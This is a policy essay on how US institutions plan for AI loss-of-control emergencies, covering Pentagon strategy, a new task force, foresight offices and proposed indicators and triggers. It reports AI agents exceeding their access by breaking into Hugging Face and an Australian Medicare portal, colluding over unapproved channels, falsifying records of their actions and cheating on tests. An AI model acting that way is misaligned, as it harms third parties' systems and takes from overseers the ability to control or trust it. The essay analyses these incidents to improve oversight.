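The Pentagon's main AI policy is to use more AI sooner. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that one will find new ways to use AI in combat and another will use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets. The strategy requires officials to write "any lawful use" into new AI contracts within 180 days, and it does not mention ethical use.

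According to Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth also wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. People who fear loss of control are worried about the same problem.

The Pentagon has serious reasons for adopting AI quickly. Hegseth told senators that AI lets American forces respond faster than an adversary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Stanley recalled that the Pentagon's older way of buying technology often delivered systems that were already obsolete when they arrived. Officials who use AI every day also learn what it can and cannot do, which players in RAND's exercises often did not know.

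Stanley's figures show how quickly use has grown. The department's general AI platform has more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 AI agents, and it has trained more than 30,000 people. Even if all of those trained are users, they make up only about one user in 40. Stanley also credited AI with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. He wrote in one place that it had cut targeting time from days to seconds, and in another from weeks to hours. These figures may refer to different stages of the work, but neither measures how often the system chose the wrong target.

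Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra testing delays a system by three months, that each month of use is worth $10 million, and that testing would prevent half the loss from a serious fault. If the fault has probability *q* and would cost *L*, testing pays when

0.5 × *q* × *L* > $30 million.

Testing a tool that summarises documents, where a fault might cost $100 million, is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 60%. For a system that controls military networks, where a fault might cost $10 billion, the threshold is 0.6%. In wartime, if each month of using the network system were worth $1 billion, its threshold would also be 60%. Hegseth's ranking is sensible for many office tools and perhaps for some weapons in wartime, but it is a poor rule for a whole department.

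Section 1513 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of making AI more secure against the harm of slowing it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists several related duties. The NSA must advise on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by other states, and the intelligence agencies must have policies for testing standards that cover safety and trustworthiness. Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must also tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

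On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2026 | Faster procurement of advanced AI models |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report |
| 1 June 2027 | Framework for assessing AI models |
| 31 December 2027 | Steering committee closes |
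| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems |

The Pentagon therefore had to speed up its buying eight months before the framework for judging what it buys was due. The assessments due in 2028 also leave out some of the systems that matter most for loss of control. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, and that systems still in research or testing do not count. The most powerful experimental systems may have only a few dozen users.

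The Pentagon would need AI companies' help in a crisis, but its relations with them are not always good. In February it quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, a leading developer, over contract terms.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump uses the term for AI in general, and on 29 September he had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A government report on "super intelligence" may now be about any AI, including a program that drafts letters, and officials who want to warn about superintelligence in the researchers' sense will have to explain the difference.

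Three other officials help lead the force: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Hegseth is also a member, and the Hindustan Times names two outside participants: David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

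The White House has released few details, so most of what is publicly known about the charter comes from press reports. The force will examine AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. Such a rule would be useful on almost any view of AI, because officials can't learn from incidents that companies don't disclose.

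Much of this work is organised by sector, like Britain's treatment of AI in its risk assessment. This is a practical way to find weak points in a power grid or a bank, but it is less suited to a loss of control over AI.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the steering committee's. Michael is a vice chair of one body and a member of the other by law, so the two could easily share their work. If they agree, their conclusions may not be independent.

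Clayton's appointment brings AI policy closer to the agencies with the best secret information. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. If they get that role, the government would depend less on developers' claims about their own products.

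The appointment also gives Clayton two jobs that can conflict. As director of national intelligence, he oversees analysts whose standards require them to be independent of political considerations. He also heads the force, a job that requires him to help keep America ahead in AI and recommend policy. If an analyst concluded that a policy he recommended would fail, the analyst would be contradicting their own director.

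Democrats in Congress doubted that the force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

Kupor gave a partial answer in a television interview on 12 October. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He described outside auditors who would report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. If the force recommends this and the government does it, Gottheimer will get the protections he wants. Trahan's objection would remain, because the next president could abolish the force or ignore its report.

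Kupor also argued against a general slowdown because other countries would continue. That is a reasonable objection to the United States slowing down alone, but not to testing or compulsory reporting, which the force is considering anyway. On the difficulty of controlling more capable systems, he said that safeguards would evolve with the technology, but experts disagree about whether they will keep up.

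The clearest follow-up so far came on 5 November, when the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign governments, international criminal groups and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. The task force is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's force. One of its leaders wants to press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Because prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken a law, the task force is not a substitute for long-range planning.

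### Who is left to look further ahead

The steering committee has at most about two years, and the Super Intelligence Force has four months to produce its report. Two older offices were designed for longer-term questions.

In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had commissioned the climate scenario of 2003. He had its staff moved to other jobs and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's new priorities. Senator Charles Grassley had complained for years that the office spent its money on outside studies and produced few real net assessments. But even a good successor would have to start without much of the old office's experience.

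The other was the Strategic Futures Group, part of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the intelligence agencies. Every four years the council published *Global Trends*, a report on roughly the next 20 years. The 2021 edition described five scenarios for the world in 2040. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the group in 2025.

Such offices can be badly wrong, as the dates in the climate scenario show. But they didn't have to buy weapons or promote technology, so they could spend time on a danger that might be 15 years away or never come. An office that has to deliver AI tools this year has little reason to do that.

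The council's regular work has suffered too. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), a Reuters report of 3 November, found that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 during a dispute with Gabbard's office. One intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some in recent months. An earlier version, published by NDTV as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026), adds that the council had lost staff and was producing assessments more slowly. Five current and former officials said that none of the assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

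The agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official in Clayton's office said the number of assessments was close to its historic trend. Most of the critics spoke anonymously, and some had lost influence under Trump. Both sides may be partly right, because the council could publish nearly as many papers as before with less help from the CIA.

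A joint assessment would be especially useful for AI because the evidence is spread across agencies. The NSA knows most about cyber attacks, the CIA about foreign leaders' intentions and the Defense Intelligence Agency about other countries' armed forces. If each agency writes its own paper, a president can choose the answer he prefers. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". In a joint paper, the agencies have to explain where they disagree.

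Reuters also quoted two former officials and one serving official who said that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects this affected. AI could easily become one of them, since Trump has promised not to let regulation stifle it and has relied on a voluntary agreement with the companies. An analyst who thought the agreement inadequate might be afraid to say so in writing.

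Clayton may improve matters. Tension between his office and the CIA has eased since Gabbard resigned in June, and one official told Reuters that Clayton values the council in a way Gabbard did not. He could ask it for a joint estimate on AGI that records each agency's probabilities and any dissent, which would require few resources.

For now, much of the public long-range work on AGI takes place outside government, at RAND and similar institutes. They can publish their methods and invite criticism, but they cannot order intelligence agencies to find out what a Chinese laboratory is doing. At Stanford University's Hoover Institution, former officials from both parties are working on plans to rebuild the intelligence agencies under the next president. That president will take office in January 2029, more than a year after the steering committee closes.

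## Applying the earlier lessons to advanced AI

Officials writing an American plan for advanced AI will have less agreed science to rely on than the NSA had when it began replacing its codes. Cryptographers were unsure only about when the danger would arrive, but AI experts also dispute its mechanism and size. Mosca's inequality is little help because it requires a date for one event, and AI experts disagree about which event that should be.

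### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The most capable AI systems run inside companies before anyone else can use them, so outsiders can't test them at that stage. In the earlier cases, anyone could try to break a proposed code, and oceanographers from many countries can measure the Atlantic. According to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, these internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and the government had no oversight of what they could do. In the dispute over nuclear winter, the Pentagon kept its target lists from outside scientists, but the government that had to decide at least had that information, whereas AI companies can keep theirs from the government too.

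Companies can also decide how much outsiders see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine only what had happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment, and its findings embarrassed OpenAI. But METR could not establish when OpenAI first knew about the agents' behaviour, because that was outside its remit.

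Rivals may react to a plan for advanced AI, whereas a government's contingency planning does not affect an ocean current. China will study American plans and may change its own. Soviet leaders might also have reacted to new American nuclear targets, but the reaction could be stronger with AI, because a project to protect a country from AGI may need the same scientists and chips as a project to build it first.

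Not every reaction is harmful. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's emergency planning classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In 2025, a Chinese standards committee also added preventing loss of control to its AI principles. If each government learns that the other is preparing to contain an accident, neither has much reason to feel threatened.

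AI systems can affect the evidence about themselves, a problem oceanographers don't face with currents, even though they have to correct for faulty instruments. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may behave differently in tests than in use. In the July attack, some agents made it look as if they had run different commands from the ones they ran. METR found successful examples in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though it called them small-scale.

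### Planning more slowly than AI changes

Congress passed Section 1535 into law on 18 December 2025 and asked for the steering committee's report by 31 January 2027, 13.4 months later. Suppose that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured in human working time, doubles every four months. There would be 3.35 doublings before the report was due, and

2^3.35 ≈ 10,

so systems could handle tasks about ten times as long as when Congress gave the order. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

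| Doubling time | Growth in 13.4 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 times |
| 4 months | 10 times |
| 7 months | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times |

These figures have several limits. Naam's objection applies here too, since growth may be much slower on work that is messier than the tests. The figures also depend on whether a system has to succeed half the time or four times in five. Long tasks are harder to test. A tenfold increase on the 3.1 hours METR had recorded by May 2026 would be 31 hours, so testers would need many problems that take a skilled person most of a week. A system that can do tasks ten times as long is also not ten times as dangerous, because one new skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software, may matter more than several doublings in task length.

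Even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for a committee that describes current AI and then recommends rules. If the doubling time is four months, the tasks AI systems can do will be nearly 70% longer at each quarterly meeting than at the previous one. Iceland, by contrast, can review its plans for the Atlantic current every few years without finding them obsolete.

Rules that refer to what a system can do or has done still apply when progress is faster or slower than the committee expected. Writing such rules would help more than holding faster meetings, which would help only a little. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) similarly recommends preparing contingency plans for AI risks so that officials can act quickly when evidence arrives.

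### Three emergencies on paper

Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined whether the American government could detect and respond to an AI emergency in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They chose plausible scenarios and did not estimate their probabilities. They warn in a note that scientists may not agree on the risks "until we are dangerously close to an emergency scenario".

Two of the three scenarios involve a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and no government can recall the copies.

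| Scenario | How the government might find out | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses AI to automate its own AI research and loses control of the result | Regular interviews with company researchers, tests, company reports, whistleblowers | Within 48 hours, halt development, secure the weights and call in experts |
| A foreign state steals a powerful model and runs it without safeguards | Intelligence on the thieves' plans | Tighten security before the theft |
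| A company publishes a model's weights, and users remove the safeguards and design biological weapons | Interviews with staff, whistleblowers | Restrict publication beforehand |

The first scenario is the only one in which the government can still do much once the emergency has begun. In the other two, it has to act before it can be sure there is a danger.

Wasil and colleagues also looked for places where a warning could get lost. A company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to report it. A junior official might hear of the problem and not know whom to tell. A senior official might not understand why a system that is good at AI research is a security matter. Their remedies include hotlines with trained staff, an office for AI emergencies, regular drills, and inspectors based inside companies, as at nuclear power stations.

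These recommendations are stronger than the scenarios behind them, because a hotline or a drill would be useful even if the emergency took another form. The loss-of-control scenario runs from automated research to engineered pandemics and robot factories, and Wasil and colleagues admit that this particular version is quite unlikely. They also suggest that the government would probably take over the most advanced AI development and seek a treaty with China, or restrict China's access to computing power if no treaty was possible. Those would be enormous commitments, and no government should make them just because a scenario is vivid.

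The paper treated President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report safety tests, as a first step towards better detection, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2026, CNAS found that officials often learned of serious incidents only when companies chose to disclose them.

### What a plan could contain

The easiest measures to justify are those that would be useful in every scenario. Better testers could expose a dangerous system, a disappointing one or a company's false claims. The government's main technical unit for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about $88 million. Independent analyses cited by CNAS recommend between $59 million and $100 million. Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would help after a storm or an AI accident.

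RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers often foresee the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for its hardest form. This is a good reason to plan for severe cases, but a weaker reason to spend as if they were likely, since officials could also assume the worst about pandemics, Taiwan and the Atlantic current.

A plan then needs indicators to watch for and triggers for acting on them. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control, and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response to an incident. An official could therefore receive an accurate warning and still have no rule for acting on it.

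The action should also suit the kind of failure. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases in which a system resists control. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers that are quick to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. For a hostile system, he proposes steps that officials authorise one at a time, from isolating a single system to cutting off networks and, at the extreme, electricity. When officials cannot yet tell which kind of failure they face, a short automatic halt is a sensible first step because an unnecessary one does little damage.

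Somebody must have the power to make the harder decisions. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. A national plan can answer the domestic version of that question by naming an official and a deputy, the law that lets them order a halt, and how long the order lasts. For decisions between countries, Chatham House suggests using existing bodies that can act without a new treaty, such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates responses to financial crises.

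The plan also needs a condition for ending containment. Gruetzemacher would keep it in place until the threat is gone, because a hidden copy of a hostile system could restart once networks reopened. But nobody can prove that no copy exists, so a government that insisted on proof might never reconnect its hospitals and banks.

A tolerable level of risk is a more practical test. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that a copy survives, and that a thorough search would find it four times in five. One search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 17%. After three such searches it is

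0.2³ / (0.2³ + 1) ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. The searches would have to use different methods, since a copy that escapes one method once may escape it every time. Officials could agree before any emergency on the level at which they would reopen each service, and a hospital might reasonably accept more risk than a missile base.

Special powers and offices should also expire unless Congress renews them. Otherwise a plan for AI could continue after the reasons for it no longer hold, as the remote viewing programme did.

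### A short list of indicators

Many warning signs are too common to be useful. CNAS reports that METR found cheating in at least one in six successful attempts by leading models at its hardest tasks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. An emergency plan triggered by cheating would always be active. The six indicators below are more specific, with more burdensome actions for more serious signs.

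| Indicator | Action |
|---|---|
| 1. A system gets past a limit that its operator set on access to networks or data | The developer stops the run and reports it to the government within three days |
| 2. Systems that should work separately communicate through an unapproved channel | Outside testers examine the records |
| 3. A system falsifies the record of its actions | The developer monitors it with separate tools, and officials stop relying on its earlier test results |
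| 4. A system enters somebody else's computers without permission | The developer tells the victim and the national cyber agency within a day |
| 5. A system obtains administrator access to its operator's own infrastructure | The developer suspends similar models until outsiders confirm that they are contained |
| 6. A system keeps running after its operator tries to stop it, or copies itself beyond the operator's reach | The named official may order data centres or networks to disconnect |

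Two incidents in 2026 offer a way to test the earlier lessons. In the first, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, one of them for internal use only. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently found a way to share messages and files. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the hacking test was scored.

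In the second case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. When an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some data, the agent broke in and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Indicator | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gets past an access limit | Yes, by late May | Yes, 19 June |
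| 2. Uses an unapproved channel | Yes, in May | None reported |
| 3. Falsifies records | Yes, in July | None reported |
| 4. Enters outside computers | Yes, about 11 July | Yes, 19 June |
| 5. Gains administrator access to its operator's infrastructure | Yes, about 19 July | None reported |
| 6. Resists stopping or copies itself out of reach | None reported | None reported |

The first indicator would have given about six weeks' warning of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call looked into the alert and, with no rule requiring them to stop the test, decided it could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have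 led to an earlier response.

Anthropic's experience shows why the list needs more than one indicator of escape. The company reviewed its tests and found that its models had entered three outside companies' systems since April. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, says a contractor had left the models with internet access by mistake. The models had no barrier to get past on the way out, so the first indicator might not have appeared until they reached the outside companies' defences. The fourth indicator would have covered the break-ins either way.

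This is a generous test, because anyone can make a list fit an incident that has already happened. But the worry about escape already appears in the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, where safety staff fear that a system will soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure research space. The agents of 2026 were trying to score well or find an answer, rather than gathering resources for a takeover like the system in the scenario, so a planner who watched only for a system seeking power would have missed them.

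False alarms could still make the list unworkable. OpenAI's later review of its models covered billions of runs. If one harmless run in a million showed a given indicator, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. The first two indicators may be about that common, so they should lead only to a pause and a report. Officials would need a year or two of reports to learn how often each indicator appears without harm following.

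Neither incident was a full loss of control. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI first treated the attack as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Axios adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for such methods. The incidents show that AI systems can do serious things their operators did not intend, but they do not show whether people could still stop a much more capable system.

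### How long governments waited to hear

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
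| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked daily. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security coordinator also did not learn of the breach until nine days after that email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

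A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have cut at least 26 days from the 92 that passed before the prime minister's office knew. It would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find and record the breach, so a reporting law also needs a rule on how closely developers monitor their systems. CNAS makes a similar point about the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, and wants companies to disclose how they monitor their models as well as what went wrong. To avoid losing another nine days internally, the Australian government needs only a monitored contact address and a list of people to call, not a law.

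American authorities heard about the Hugging Face attack sooner, but from the victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had done it. Until then, much like the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency, officials faced an attack by AI agents with no known owner, which could have led a president who suspected China to make a serious mistake.

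By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including some governments, about unwanted activity by its models. It generally withholds the organisations' names, so a government may have to ask its agencies one by one to find out how many are affected.

### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for the "normal technology" view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject policies that assume superintelligent AI will escape, and favour resilience, meaning general measures that limit damage from many causes. They also fear that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

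One can accept much of their advice without sharing their forecast. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects advanced AI to bring large benefits but also regular accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that in complex, tightly linked systems, some failures will combine in ways nobody can foresee, whatever safety devices people add. Jackson concludes that a country should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents.

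An invented example shows what this could mean for a race. One country adopts advanced AI now, gains $100 billion a year and loses $40 billion of it to accidents. Another starts three years later with the same gains but loses only $10 billion a year. Their totals are equal after *t* years when

60*t* = 90(*t* − 3), that is, when *t* = 9.

The slower and more careful country is ahead from the tenth year. The example fails if the first country can use its three-year lead to stop the second from catching up, which is the "wonder weapon" scenario that Mitre and Predd worry about.

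Resilience should get most of the money in a plan, because it is useful in nearly every future, including one in which AI advances less than expected. But it can't be the whole plan. Hugging Face was resilient enough to detect and stop the attack, but only OpenAI could have prevented it, by ending the test in June. Resilience also can't take a dangerous model out of circulation once somebody has published its weights. Reporting rules and testing inside companies address those gaps at modest cost, and they would also produce evidence on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

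### Secrecy and the race

A second objection is that security agencies will treat AI as they treat other threats, by classifying the evidence and trying to get ahead of rivals. There is already some sign of this in the Pentagon's AI strategy. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes the strategy as calling for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI adoption. CNAS (2025) describes proposals from a wider debate, ranging from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI to military strikes to stop anyone from building it, and recommends starting from humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

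The objection holds for plans meant to win because, as Mitre warned, a crash programme might push China into a race. Secrecy would also remove the outside checks that corrected mistakes about cooling and exposed a weak code.

The argument is much less convincing against emergency planning. A government can publish its indicators, its reporting rules and the name of the official in charge without helping an enemy, and it can invite China to do the same. Only a few things have to stay secret, such as unpatched software flaws and the weights of dangerous models. A civilian agency should run the incident system, because companies and foreign governments will share more with a body that doesn't also plan attacks. Intelligence agencies are still needed to find out what rivals are building, and their estimates could make a race less likely if they showed that China was further behind than American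 officials feared.

### Harms that already exist

Critics also object that speculative scenarios take money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Jackson's list of recent incidents includes AI agents that leaked private data or wiped companies' code, chatbots that gave harmful advice, and false accusations against people. CNAS, which supports planning for advanced AI, agrees that the country must avoid policies "built solely on speculative fears".

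Australia's experience partly supports this objection. Hackers who broke into the insurer Medibank in 2022 obtained personal details and health claims of about 9.7 million current and former customers. The OpenAI agent took aggregate statistics and some file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. A government that ranked the two incidents by harm would spend any additional money on defending against ordinary criminals.

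The agent's breach matters mainly for what it revealed, because a more capable system might do far more damage with the same method. That is a good reason to study such breaches, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending on the extreme cases. Officials' time is also limited, and a month spent planning how to disconnect the power grid from a rogue AI leaves less time for work on fraud or on faulty software in benefit offices.

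A fair compromise is to judge each measure by whether it would have helped in a past incident. Incident reporting, monitoring and staff who can test AI systems would have helped. Plans to shut down national infrastructure would not, so they should remain cheap studies until a more serious indicator appears. Australia's first repair easily meets this test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the statistics to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected site, which should also help keep out human hackers.
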